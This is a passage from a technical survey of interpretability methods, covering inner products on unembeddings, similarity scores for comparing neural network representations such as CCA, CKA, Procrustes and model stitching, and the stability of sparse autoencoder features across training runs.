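where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary. The change of coordinates turns C into A⁻ᵀCA⁻¹, so its inverse becomes AC⁻¹Aᵀ. The new inner product is d₁ᵀA⁻¹(AC⁻¹Aᵀ)A⁻ᵀd₂, in which every A cancels. In the example, if C is the identity matrix at first, it becomes the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The new inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is then 0, so the two directions are still perpendicular.

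Park and colleagues call this a causal inner product. They want two concepts to be perpendicular if we could change either one without the other, as with a word's language and its grammatical gender. To derive C⁻¹ from this requirement, they assume that such concepts are statistically independent for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary.

That assumption is needed because other inner products are invariant too. One is d₁ᵀKd₂, where K is the covariance matrix of the text vectors f over some collection of texts. The change of coordinates turns K into AKAᵀ, and every A cancels again. Since dᵀf is the log of the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, this inner product is the covariance of two such log-ratios across the texts. If C is the identity and K has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), then d₁ and d₂ have a cosine similarity of 0 under C⁻¹ and 0.5 under K.

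Both answers are valid. The rule based on C⁻¹ describes how the tokens are spread out, while the one based on K describes how the predictions vary in a particular collection of texts. Counting common tokens more heavily than rare ones would change C and give another answer. Invariance rules out the ordinary inner product but leaves a choice among the others, and that choice has to follow from the purpose of the comparison. Choosing an inner product because it makes certain concepts perpendicular would make it circular to cite those right angles as a discovery, so the choice can only be tested on concepts that played no part in it.

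### What to state about learned filters

Readers can judge a claim about individual filters if its authors give the following information:

- **Objective.** Name the score, the number of filters and the maps that leave the score unchanged.
- **Selection.** State what picked these filters from the equally good ones, such as a noise term, a weight penalty, a length constraint, the order of training or a convention in the software. Give the noise variance relative to the variance of the data.
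- **Repeated runs.** Train from several random starting points, and report the principal angles between the spans and the cosine similarity of matched filters.
- **Coordinates.** Describe the units and preprocessing of the inputs, and the inner product behind any angle.
- **Patterns.** Show each filter's pattern beside its weights, and list the other filters in the bank.
- **Comparison axes.** For a claim that an axis has a meaning, report how well random rotations and the best rotation match the same concept on new data.

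## Comparing the representations of two models

Researchers compare two neural networks by running both on the same examples and recording the features each produces. The networks may have different numbers of features, and even when the numbers match, the first feature of one may not correspond to the first feature of the other. A similarity score summarizes the comparison in one number. Training can leave one network's features rotated, stretched or reordered relative to the other's, so choosing a score means deciding which of these differences to ignore.

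Let X be the matrix of the first network's features, with one row for each of the n examples and one column for each feature, and let Y be the corresponding matrix for the second network. We subtract the mean from every column. Mixing the first network's features by an invertible matrix G replaces X with XG. In the formulas below, ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X.

### Six scores

The first score is the average of the correlations from canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Applying an invertible linear transformation to either network's features doesn't change these correlations. To compute them, let the columns of Q_X be an orthonormal basis for the column space of X, and define Q_Y the same way for Y. The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y.

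Linear regression predicts each feature of X from the features of Y. The score is the fraction of X's variance that the predictions explain, ‖Q_YᵀX‖²/‖X‖². It is invariant to any invertible mixing of Y's features. For X, it is invariant only to rotations and uniform rescaling, because stretching one feature gives that feature a larger share of the total variance. Swapping the two networks generally changes the score.

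CCA gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as any other, although such directions are often noise. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) therefore applies CCA only to the principal components that explain most of the variance in each network. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) gives about 95% as a typical threshold. SVCCA is not invariant to every invertible map, because stretching a feature can change which components are kept. Suppose two networks share their first feature and have unrelated second features, all with variance 1. The average canonical correlation is 0.5. If the first feature becomes ten times larger in both networks, it accounts for 99.01% of the variance. SVCCA with a 99% threshold then drops the second features and returns 1.

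Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares examples instead of features. The matrix XXᵀ holds the inner product of every pair of examples in the first network, and YYᵀ holds the same for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity of these two tables of numbers, which equals

‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Rotations preserve inner products and a uniform rescaling cancels, so neither affects the score. Stretching a single feature does.

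The Procrustes distance is the minimum of ‖X − YQ‖ over all orthogonal Q, which is the difference left after the best rotation or reflection. Nelson and colleagues reported errors of this kind after rigid alignment. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) notes that the distance depends on the overall scale of the features, while a related angle does not. The cosine of that angle is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, divided by ‖X‖‖Y‖.

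One-to-one matching allows only a reordering of the units. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) defines it as the smallest ‖X − YP‖ over all matrices P that reorder the columns of Y. The paper also describes a version that reports the average correlation between matched units. Rescaling any unit by a positive factor doesn't change this correlation, so this version has the same invariance as a ReLU layer.

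Let X have two uncorrelated features with variance 1, and let Y be the same except that its first feature is ten times larger. Each network's features predict the other's perfectly, so the canonical correlations are both 1. After dividing by the number of examples, XᵀX = diag(1, 1), YᵀY = diag(100, 1) and YᵀX = diag(10, 1), so the CKA score is (100 + 1)/(√2 · √10,001) ≈ 0.71. The last column of the table shows the results when Y is instead X rotated by 45°.

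| Score | Changes that leave it the same | First feature × 10 | Rotation by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | any invertible map of either network | 1 | 1 |
| Regression of X on Y | any invertible map of Y, rotation and uniform rescaling of X | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA, 99% threshold | rotation and uniform rescaling, and other invertible maps if the same components survive | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | rotation and uniform rescaling | 0.71 | 1 |
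| Procrustes, cosine of the angle | rotation and uniform rescaling | 0.77 | 1 |
| One-to-one matching, correlation | reordering and positive rescaling of each unit | 1 | 0.71 |

### The problem of too few examples

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a similarity score s that is invariant to all invertible linear maps can't distinguish representations that are at least as wide as the number of examples. Let X and Y be matrices with n rows (one per example), p columns and rank n, which requires p ≥ n. Let Z be any third representation. If s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible A, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).

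The proof constructs an invertible matrix that turns X into Y. The n rows of X are independent, so we can add p − n rows below them to make a square invertible matrix X′. Extending Y in the same way gives Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and satisfies X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation are XA = Y. Therefore s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

With n features, a trained network and a table of random numbers have a perfect mean canonical correlation of 1. If the columns are centred, n − 1 features are enough, because subtracting the means removes one dimension.

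The score is inflated well before that point. For two unrelated sets of 512 random features on 1,000 examples, the squared canonical correlations average about 0.51. Linear CKA is also inflated. It is about 0.34 here if the random features all have the same variance, and it approaches 1 as the number of features grows. This inflation is usually smaller for trained networks, because a few directions hold most of their variance. A simple baseline is to shuffle the examples of one network and recompute the score.

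### A test with known answers

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a sanity check for networks that have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights. Each layer of one network should be most similar to the same layer of another. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and counted how often each score was highest for the matching layer. They repeated the test with ten 12-sublayer transformers trained to translate English into German. The transformer column shows accuracy for representations taken from the residual stream.

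| Score | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6% | 95.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1% | 84.7% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% |

People usually cite the first column to argue for CKA. Guessing among the nine layers would give about 11%, so CCA did no better than chance. The second column is evidence against preferring CKA in general, because CCA did better than linear CKA there. A version of CKA that replaces the inner product with a function of the distance between examples reached 98.1% on the transformers, but only 76.2% with a different setting for what counts as a short distance.

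The number of examples probably explains much of the contrast. An early layer of the convolutional networks produces 16,384 numbers per image, about a third as many as there are training images, so CCA finds high correlations between that layer and almost anything. The transformer layers all have the same width, and Kornblith and colleagues compared them on 75,804 tokens.

They also used CKA to examine how much two runs share. In the layer just before the output, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the number of classes. This fits the result that a ten-class classifier's predictions determine only nine weighted sums of its last representation.

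### Moving between the scores with ridge regularization

CCA and CKA both compare principal components, and differ in how much weight they give to each. Let uᵢ be the values that the i-th principal component of X takes on the examples, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be its variance. Write u′ⱼ and λ′ⱼ for the components of Y. Both scores then have the form

Σ wᵢw′ⱼ(uᵢᵀu′ⱼ)² / √(Σwᵢ² · Σw′ⱼ²),

where the sum in the numerator runs over all pairs of components. Setting every weight to 1 gives the mean squared canonical correlation for two networks of equal width. Setting each weight to the component's variance gives linear CKA.

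Ridge regularization adds a penalty κ on large weights to CCA, which makes it less sensitive to low-variance directions. Kornblith and colleagues show that, after normalization, this amounts to using

wᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

At κ = 0, every weight is 1 and the score equals the CCA score. When κ is very large, wᵢ is close to λᵢ/κ, the factor 1/κ cancels, and the score approaches CKA. In the example where Y's first feature is ten times larger, the score falls from 1 at κ = 0 to 0.95 at κ = 1, 0.77 at κ = 10 and 0.72 at κ = 100, approaching a limit of 0.71. If κ is zero for Y and very large for X, the score approaches the regression fit of X on Y, up to a factor that doesn't depend on how the two networks are related.

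κ effectively sets the variance below which a component is ignored. Kornblith and colleagues advise against tuning it for exploratory work. Tuning κ to improve predictions on held-out data is slow, the chosen value depends on the sample size, and a tuned κ makes it less clear what "similar" means.

### Which differences should count?

The case for ignoring every invertible map is that the next layer can undo it. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) make this principle more precise. They argue that a score should ignore exactly the changes that leave the model's output probabilities the same. Stretching is one such change in the last layer of a language model, so the features there can change from X to Y in the example above without affecting any prediction, even though CKA drops to 0.71.

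Kornblith and colleagues argue that a comparison of representations should ignore only rotations of the features. They point out that rotating the features does not affect gradient descent, but stretching them changes what a network learns next, because gradient descent learns faster along directions with more variance. They also find that separately trained networks have similar large principal components, which suggests that the relative variance along different directions carries information. The argument from gradient descent is weaker for networks trained with Adam, because Adam's steps depend on the choice of axes.

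Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, argue that treating representations as equivalent up to rotation can be both too permissive and too strict. Shuffling the positions in an image-like layer is an orthogonal map, so it leaves CKA unchanged even though it destroys the spatial structure that later layers use. Adding 1,000 random coordinates to a representation, on the other hand, lowers CKA even though a later layer could ignore them. If the original representation has ten uncorrelated features of variance 1 and the added coordinates are noise with the same variance, CKA between the old and new versions falls to 0.10. Regression handles this case better because the enlarged representation still predicts the original one perfectly.

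They propose testing directly whether one network can use another's features:

1. Take the first layers of network B and the remaining layers of network A, and freeze both.
2. Connect them with one simple trainable layer. For convolutional networks, this layer mixes the channels at each position but can't move information between positions.
3. Train only the connecting layer on the task.
4. Subtract A's original error from the error of the combined network. The difference is the stitching penalty.

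The choice of connecting layer determines which transformations the comparison ignores. A penalty of 3% means that swapping in B's layers lowers accuracy by at most three percentage points. For networks that differed only in their starting weights, Bansal and colleagues found penalties of up to 3%. They also compared an image classifier with a network that had learned its features without labels. CKA between matching layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, but no stitching penalty exceeded 3%. Untrained first layers gave large penalties, especially at later layers, so the connecting layer alone doesn't explain the low penalties. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, as when features learned from 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000.

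A low penalty doesn't mean that two representations are alike, though. Suppose B's features are just ten numbers that indicate the class. The connecting layer could turn each class into a typical activation for A, and A would probably classify it correctly, even though B has discarded everything else about the image. Stitching also takes longer than computing a score, and its result depends on the task.

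*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) defines a family of distances between representations. The researcher chooses which maps to allow, such as reorderings, rotations or, after whitening, all invertible maps. A partly whitened version lies between Procrustes and CCA, much like the ridge penalty. For convolutional layers, the paper allows rotations of the channels but only shifts of the image, which answers the objection about shuffled positions. Estimates of the distance need more examples to converge when more maps are allowed.

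All the distances in this family obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. One minus a correlation can violate it. If A and B are 30° apart, B and C are 30° apart, and A and C are 60° apart, one minus the cosine gives 0.13, 0.13 and 0.50, and 0.50 is more than the sum of the other two. Using the angle itself as the distance avoids this. Williams and colleagues found violations in about 10% of 100,000 pairs of image networks and 1.5% of pairs of mouse brain areas. Violations matter when researchers sort many networks into groups, because clustering methods often assume that two items close to a third are close to each other.

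### When the units themselves matter

Any score that ignores rotations also ignores whether individual units behave alike. Khosla and Williams developed their matching distance to measure whether they do. Strict one-to-one matching requires equal numbers of units, so they let each unit split its weight among several partners. If X has three units and Z has six, each unit of X distributes a weight of 1/3, and each unit of Z must receive a total of 1/6.

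The simpler alternative pairs every unit of X with its most correlated unit in Z, so a wide network can look similar to networks that have nothing in common. Khosla and Williams illustrate this with three networks. X and Y each have three units, with no correlation between the two networks, and Z contains copies of all six. X and Y have a similarity of 0, yet each has a similarity of 1 with Z. With divided matches, only half of X's weight can go to the copies of its units, so its similarity to Z is 0.5.

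De Varda and colleagues used the simpler kind of pairing when they found that language models' original coordinates match slightly better than random rotations of them. The flaw doesn't undermine that comparison, because rotating a model doesn't change its width. They also trained linear models to predict linguistic properties from the activations. In all 12 language models, the weights concentrated on fewer units in the original coordinates than in rotated ones, a difference that a rotation-invariant score can't detect.

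The evidence for shared units is stronger in vision and hearing. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that axes agree between individual brains, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. Its axis-sensitive measure also separated models of the brain that standard scores rated about equally. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proposes an explanation in which the constraints of a task can favour particular axes. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) cautions that an incentive for features to line up with the units doesn't guarantee that they will.

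### Similar predictions with different representations

Roeder and colleagues prove that the last-layer representations of two models agree up to an invertible linear map, but their theorem requires the models to have exactly the same output probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal probabilities aren't enough, because the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models can be as small as we like while their representations are far from linearly related.

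Suppose, for example, that a classifier has four equally common labels whose output vectors have length ρ and point east, north, west and south. Each image's representation is a vector of length 1 that points in the same direction as its label's output vector. A second classifier swaps the north and west output vectors, and moves the representations of those two labels' images to match. Both classifiers give the correct label the same high probability. Their predictions differ only in how they divide the small remaining probability among the wrong labels.

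That remainder shrinks as ρ grows. The KL divergence between the two classifiers is 0.13 at ρ = 3 and 0.0005 at ρ = 10. The representations don't depend on ρ. No linear map relates them, because the east and west labels are opposite each other in the first classifier and at right angles in the second, and a linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so their mean stays at 0.5.

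Nielsen and colleagues simulated a more extreme arrangement. As they lengthened the output vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. They note that the same effect may occur in language models, because often all but a few next tokens have almost no probability.

They also found dissimilar representations in real classifiers. They trained the same network twice on CIFAR-10, with a two-dimensional representation. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. Similar performance therefore doesn't ensure similar representations. However, the two runs also made different predictions, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so they don't show that models with nearly equal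 predictions can have dissimilar representations.

A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues compare the logarithms of the probabilities, each divided by how much it varies, so that unlikely labels count as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between representations with M dimensions is at most 2Mε. In practice the dissimilarity is never much more than 1, so for 768 dimensions the bound is useful only when ε is below about 0.00065. The CIFAR-10 networks weren't close enough for it to apply. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations.

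### Similar representations with different behaviour

A high score can also hide differences that matter. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that networks tend to represent easier features more strongly, and warns that two systems may look highly aligned when they agree on only some of their features. Scores that weight directions by variance are especially likely to mislead in this way. The two networks in the earlier example share a first feature with a standard deviation of 10 and have unrelated second features with a standard deviation of 1, and their linear CKA is 0.9999. If the task depends on the second feature, this score gives almost no information about whether the networks solve it in the same way.

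Two tasks can have identical representations and still change a model differently. During fine-tuning, each example changes the output weights in proportion to the product of its activation vector and its prediction-error vector. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) uses this to show that two tasks with the same activations can change the weights in perpendicular directions because their errors fall on different tokens, a difference that no score computed from activations alone can detect.

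Sweeney tested this on the language model Llama-3.1-8B by keeping the prompts fixed and changing only the label words. The goal was to pick the source task that would help most with a target task. Choosing by activation similarity was correct 20% of the time, no better than chance, while choosing by a score that combined activations and errors was correct 66.7% of the time. Activation similarity was competitive when the tasks came from naturally different kinds of text, so it can still be useful in those cases.

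Conversely, a low similarity score does not show that two networks perform different computations. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained thousands of recurrent networks, which process inputs one step at a time, on simple tasks. One task was to remember the most recent nonzero value, +1 or −1, on each of three input channels. SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave a similar result. But the researchers found that nearly all the networks had eight stable states, arranged in the same structure, for the eight possible memories. SVCCA scores were sometimes higher between a trained and an untrained network of the same type than between two trained networks of different types.

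### Matching the score to the question

A good starting point is a similarity score that is invariant to the layer's symmetries, such as rotations for the residual stream, or reordering and positive rescaling for ReLU units. Such a score won't show a difference between two networks that are equivalent at that layer. A researcher may still want a stricter score, for instance to find out whether training favours particular units.

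| Question | Suitable comparison | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Do both networks contain the same linearly readable information? | canonical correlations | far more examples than features, and a baseline with shuffled examples |
| Does one network contain everything in the other? | regression in both directions | accuracy on examples left out of the fit |
| Do both networks place the same examples close together? | linear CKA or Procrustes distance | whether a few high-variance directions dominate the score |
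| Do individual units respond alike? | one-to-one or soft matching | the score after random rotations |
| Can one network's later layers use the other's features? | stitching | the penalty for an untrained network |
| Will fine-tuning on two tasks change the model in similar ways? | gradients, or activations and errors together | whether the tasks share an output vocabulary |
| Do both networks compute the answer in the same way? | interventions, or the stable states of a recurrent network | whether untrained networks of the same type give the same result |

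*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that Procrustes distance, suitably normalized, sets upper and lower limits on how much linear decoders trained on the two networks differ, averaged over many possible tasks. A small distance therefore supports a claim about decoding in general, but a researcher who cares about one task should train a decoder for it on each network and compare the results.

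## Whether sparse autoencoder features recur across training runs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a neural network's activations from a large dictionary of learned directions, using only a few of them at a time. Single coordinates of a language model often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each dictionary direction will stand for one concept instead. For an activation vector h, an SAE computes

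z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each row of W_enc is a filter, each entry of z is a feature, and each column of W_dec is the direction that a feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ. There are usually many more features than coordinates in h. Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ, while the function σ sets most features to zero. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest features and zeroes the rest. An older type uses ReLU and adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the feature values, to the loss.

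### Why SAE features can't be mixed freely

Suppose every activation lies along one of two axes, such as (3, 0) or (0, 2), and the SAE may use only one feature at a time. The decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild every activation exactly. Rotating them by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The rotation loses no information, but the SAE would now need both features to rebuild (3, 0), one of them with a negative value, which breaks the sparsity it depends on. With a single feature, the closest it can get is (1.5, 1.5), a squared error of 4.5.

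Reordering the features, along with their filters and directions, leaves the reconstruction unchanged. ReLU would also allow rescaling, but standard training rules this out by keeping every direction at length 1, so reordering is the only exact symmetry left.

Seed dependence in SAEs is therefore related to the free mixing of linear filters, but the invariance theorem doesn't explain it. SAE features can differ between runs because several dictionaries happen to fit the same activations almost equally well, or because training stops at different local optima.

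Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that, as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the activations and one trained on all of them converge to the same features, up to order. The proof assumes that both runs share an objective that their samples estimate reliably. It also makes two doubtful assumptions, that training comes close to the optimum and that every optimum has the same features up to order.

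*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) includes a classical condition for uniqueness. If each activation is an exact sum of at most m true directions, and every set of 2m directions is linearly independent, then sufficiently varied data determine the directions up to order and scale. Real SAEs leave part of the activations unexplained, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. It also doesn't hold when several true directions lie in one plane. For example, if (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and their sum, (0.5, 0.87), are all true directions, an activation of (0.5, 0.87) could come from the third feature alone or from the first two together.

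### How often features recur

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

In the conference version, Paulo and Belrose (2026) describe how they decided that two features were the same:

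1. Pair every feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest total cosine similarity between decoder directions.
2. Repeat the pairing with the encoder filters.
3. Count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine such SAEs, about 35% of the features still appeared in only one of them. The overlap fell when they used a larger dictionary or more active features, and rose with longer training.

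Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 to measure how often individual features recur. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. For each feature in one anchor SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. Of the anchor's features, 52.2% were stable, 9.8% were unstable, and the other 38% were in between.

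Features are very unlikely to reach the 0.7 cosine similarity threshold by chance. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, and among 16,384 random directions in that space, the best match for a given direction would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14. But the 0.7 threshold allows angles of up to about 45°, so two matching features can differ considerably.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the average feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 42% of Paulo and Belrose, because Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions and use a different model and a smaller dictionary. Recurrence also varied widely within their experiments. At layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B, with a dictionary of 16,384 features, 0.5% of features were unstable, compared with 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M with 65,536.

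### What the unstable features do

Unstable features are active at 0.18% of text positions on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tend to respond to spelling. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from examples of text that activated it. The model typically described unstable features as responding to letter patterns, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", and stable features as responding to things like reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart 88% of the time from the descriptions alone.

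To measure how much the features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of them to zero. In separate tests, they removed stable features and four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. By the averages above, the unstable groups had about 1.6 times as many active features. Even so, removing stable features damaged the reconstruction much more than removing unstable ones, which barely affected it. The result was similar when they put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next word.

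They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The share of stable features fell sharply, leaving most features unstable. Yet automatic descriptions of these features could still score highly at predicting when the features were active. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, and recurrence across training runs provides an additional check.

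### Do the unstable features share a subspace?

Individual linear filters can differ between training runs while their span stays the same. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the decoder directions of unstable features.

They measured effective rank, which counts the dimensions a set of directions occupies and gives less weight to those it barely uses. In sets of equal size, unstable features had an effective rank of 59–65% of the full 768 dimensions, compared with 80–81% for stable features. The main directions of one run's unstable features also accounted for nearly as much of another run's unstable features as of its own. They conclude that many unstable features may be different choices of axes within a region that all the runs share.

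However, the shared region is large. An effective rank of 59–65% means roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. Even a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of the squared length of any set of directions in this space, so any overlap has to be judged against that baseline.

In a second, more convincing test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one run, then applied it to another. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it finds with the share of its "unstable" labels that are correct, was about 0.7 in both runs. Labelling every feature unstable would score about 0.2. So unstable features occupy a recognisable part of the space in both runs, even though their individual directions differ.

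### The synthetic model

To test whether a shared subspace could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial 32-dimensional activations, each the sum of eight directions from a known set of 100. Eighty of the directions could point anywhere in the space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 unrestricted directions almost perfectly, but the features for the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25.

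This agrees with the uniqueness condition, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. But 0.25 is too low if the runs differ only in the directions of their features within the plane. A cosine similarity of at least 0.7 means that two directions are within 45.6° of each other, so a random direction in the plane matches a given one about 25% of the time. If each run had learned 20 features with random directions in the plane, a given feature would have had a match in another run about 99.7% of the time. Either many of the learned features must point partly out of the plane, or only a few of them can represent it. Gerasimov and colleagues find that the subspaces learned for this block are more similar across runs than chance predicts.

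The model shows that confining features to a small subspace is enough to make them unstable, but not that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way. The sizes of the stable and unstable groups depend on the chosen thresholds of 0.7 for a match and 5% for the end groups.

### Crowded features recur more often

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that features with close neighbours were more stable across training runs. They had expected these features to be less stable, as they would be if instability came from a choice among many similar directions.

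Researchers trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on layer 3 of Pythia-70m and measured crowding as a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 81.6% of the time. Comparing how often the two features were active identified the stable one only 61.0% of the time. Combining six such measurements from a single run identified it 86.9% of the time, which could make training several SAEs unnecessary. The method also worked on larger Pythia models, and somewhat less well on GPT-2.

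Lim and colleagues tested whether features in crowded regions recur only because such regions always contain something close enough to count as a match. They compared when matched features were active and found that these features respond to the same text as well as pointing in similar directions. With 64 active features, the values of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90 over the same text, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The correlation was highest in the most crowded regions.

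Lim and colleagues present this as evidence against an explanation based on shared subspaces. It rules out that explanation for the matches they examined, but those were all stable features, and Gerasimov and colleagues proposed the shared subspace to explain unstable ones. A region with about 500 dimensions also need not be crowded. Both studies can be right, but why isolated features fail to recur remains unexplained. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts that every run has to represent, while isolated features result from chance differences in the starting weights.

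### Whether more training removes the problem

Longer training made SAEs more alike but did not remove all their differences, which suggests that stopping too early is not the only cause. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training data for their main setup from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

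Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2 2B, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the two larger sizes, so good reconstruction shows little about whether the features have settled.

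These percentages may overstate agreement between independent runs. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched features, and two of the three have the same position in both dictionaries. With thousands of positions, that would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same weights.

### What the remedies gain and cost

Researchers have tried to make SAE features more consistent by changing the sparsity rule, the loss, the order of the features or the allowed directions, and by combining several runs.

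| Remedy | Effect on consistency | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK | unstable share falls from 9.8% to 0.3% | explained variance falls from 89.2% to 83.3% |
| JumpReLU instead of TopK | unstable share falls from 11.8% to 3.8% | about 93 active features instead of 80, for the same explained variance of 90.2% |
| L2 penalty on the weights | shared features rise from under 2% to about 35% of live ones | about 90% of features die |
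| Ordered dictionary | leading features more stable, average stability lower | slightly worse reconstruction |
| Directions anchored to the data | no gain once the starting weights differ | poor reconstruction in one test on text |
| Pooling features from several runs | most features in the new dictionary recur | several training runs, with little loss of explained variance |

The first two rows come from the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. It is the least demanding improvement in the table, since it needs only one run and loses no accuracy if a few more features may be active. Within TopK SAEs, allowing fewer active features also makes the dictionary more stable, but again makes reconstruction less accurate.

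*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds the L2 weight penalty used in linear autoencoders to TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The penalty affects only the encoder because the decoder directions have a fixed length.

The shared percentage in the table rises so much partly because fewer features survive the penalty. In one penalised SAE, only 1,699 of 16,384 features survived. If 35% of those were shared, that is about 600 features, compared with at most 330 in the full dictionary. Smaller dictionaries also tend to agree better, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that this explains most of the benefit, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE of the smaller size to check. Their starting point of under 2% is also very low. Lim and colleagues found 64% of features stable on the same layer of the same model without any weight penalty,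 though they used a smaller dictionary and a looser matching rule.

The penalty also seemed to make features more useful for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to change its output. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. But this rate includes only features with a valid automatic description, and 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised SAE had none. Counting those features as failures would reduce the 13.0% to 8.0%.

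**Ordered dictionaries.** Wang and colleagues adapted nested dropout to SAEs from linear autoencoders, where it is used to train features in order. This fixes the order of the features, but order was not the main problem, because matching features between runs already accounts for differences in order. Any further gain has to come from the change in the objective.

On artificial data with 100 known directions, the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was 0.81 for the ordered SAE and 0.48 for an ordinary SAE. On Gemma-2 2B, the ordered SAE was compared with Matryoshka SAEs, which order features only in groups. It was more stable over its first 1,000 or so features but less stable over all 4,096.

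Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that ordered training recovers the true features exactly. It relies on the claim that the best dictionary for all the partial reconstructions together is also the best when every feature is available, which isn't always true. Suppose each activation has length 1 and lies along one of two directions 60° apart, only one feature may be active, and training uses the first feature alone 80% of the time. With the true dictionary, activations along the second direction have an average squared error of 0.8. Using the first feature for them instead lowers the error to 0.75, so the true dictionary isn't optimal.

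*Archetypal SAE* (2025) constrains every decoder direction to be a weighted average of points from the data or of representative points within the data's range. The method was designed for vision models, where it appeared to make dictionaries much more stable.

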